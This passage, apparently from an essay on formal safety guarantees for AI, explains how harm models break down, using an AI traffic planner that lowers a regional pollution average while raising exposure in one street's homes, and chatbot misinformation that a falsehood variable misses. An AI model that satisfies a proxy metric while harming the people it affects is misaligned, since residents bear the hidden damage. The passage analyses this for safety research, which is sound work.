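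Now an AI system looks for a traffic plan that lowers the regional average. It sends all the lorries down one street, which reduces the average from 10 to 9.5 but raises the level in the worst home on that street to 60. Multiplying the new average by the old factor gives only about 24, because the measurements behind the factor, though accurate, were taken under the old traffic. A street-by-street calculation for the new plan would probably reveal the problem, since physical models of how air carries pollution do not depend on the old routes. The city could also put a monitor on the street and reverse the plan within days, which is soon enough if the damage builds up over years.

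Dickson gives misinformation as an example of a harm that is hard to model. A developer cannot know whether a user will post a chatbot's reply online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger, so it is unclear whose minds the model would have to include. Suppose the developer still adds a variable for the share of replies that contain a false statement. Dickson points out that a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context. If true replies misled people in the same way, the variable would be zero despite the harm, and multiplying it by any factor would still give zero.

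Even the N-cell bound fails here, because it assumes a fixed total, in which more harm in one place means less in another. Many people can read the same misleading reply, and each can pass it on to thousands more, so the chatbot's output does not limit how many people are affected.

Advocates and critics of formal guarantees largely agree about this case. Ammann does not consider guaranteed safe AI a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal specification. Gutfraind and Bier's strategies suit chatbots better because they do not require a list of every hazard. They suggest several different filters on a model's inputs and outputs, and a fallback to a safe state, such as human intervention, when something looks abnormal. A developer could also limit how many people can use a new system at first, though those users could still forward its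 replies to any number of others.
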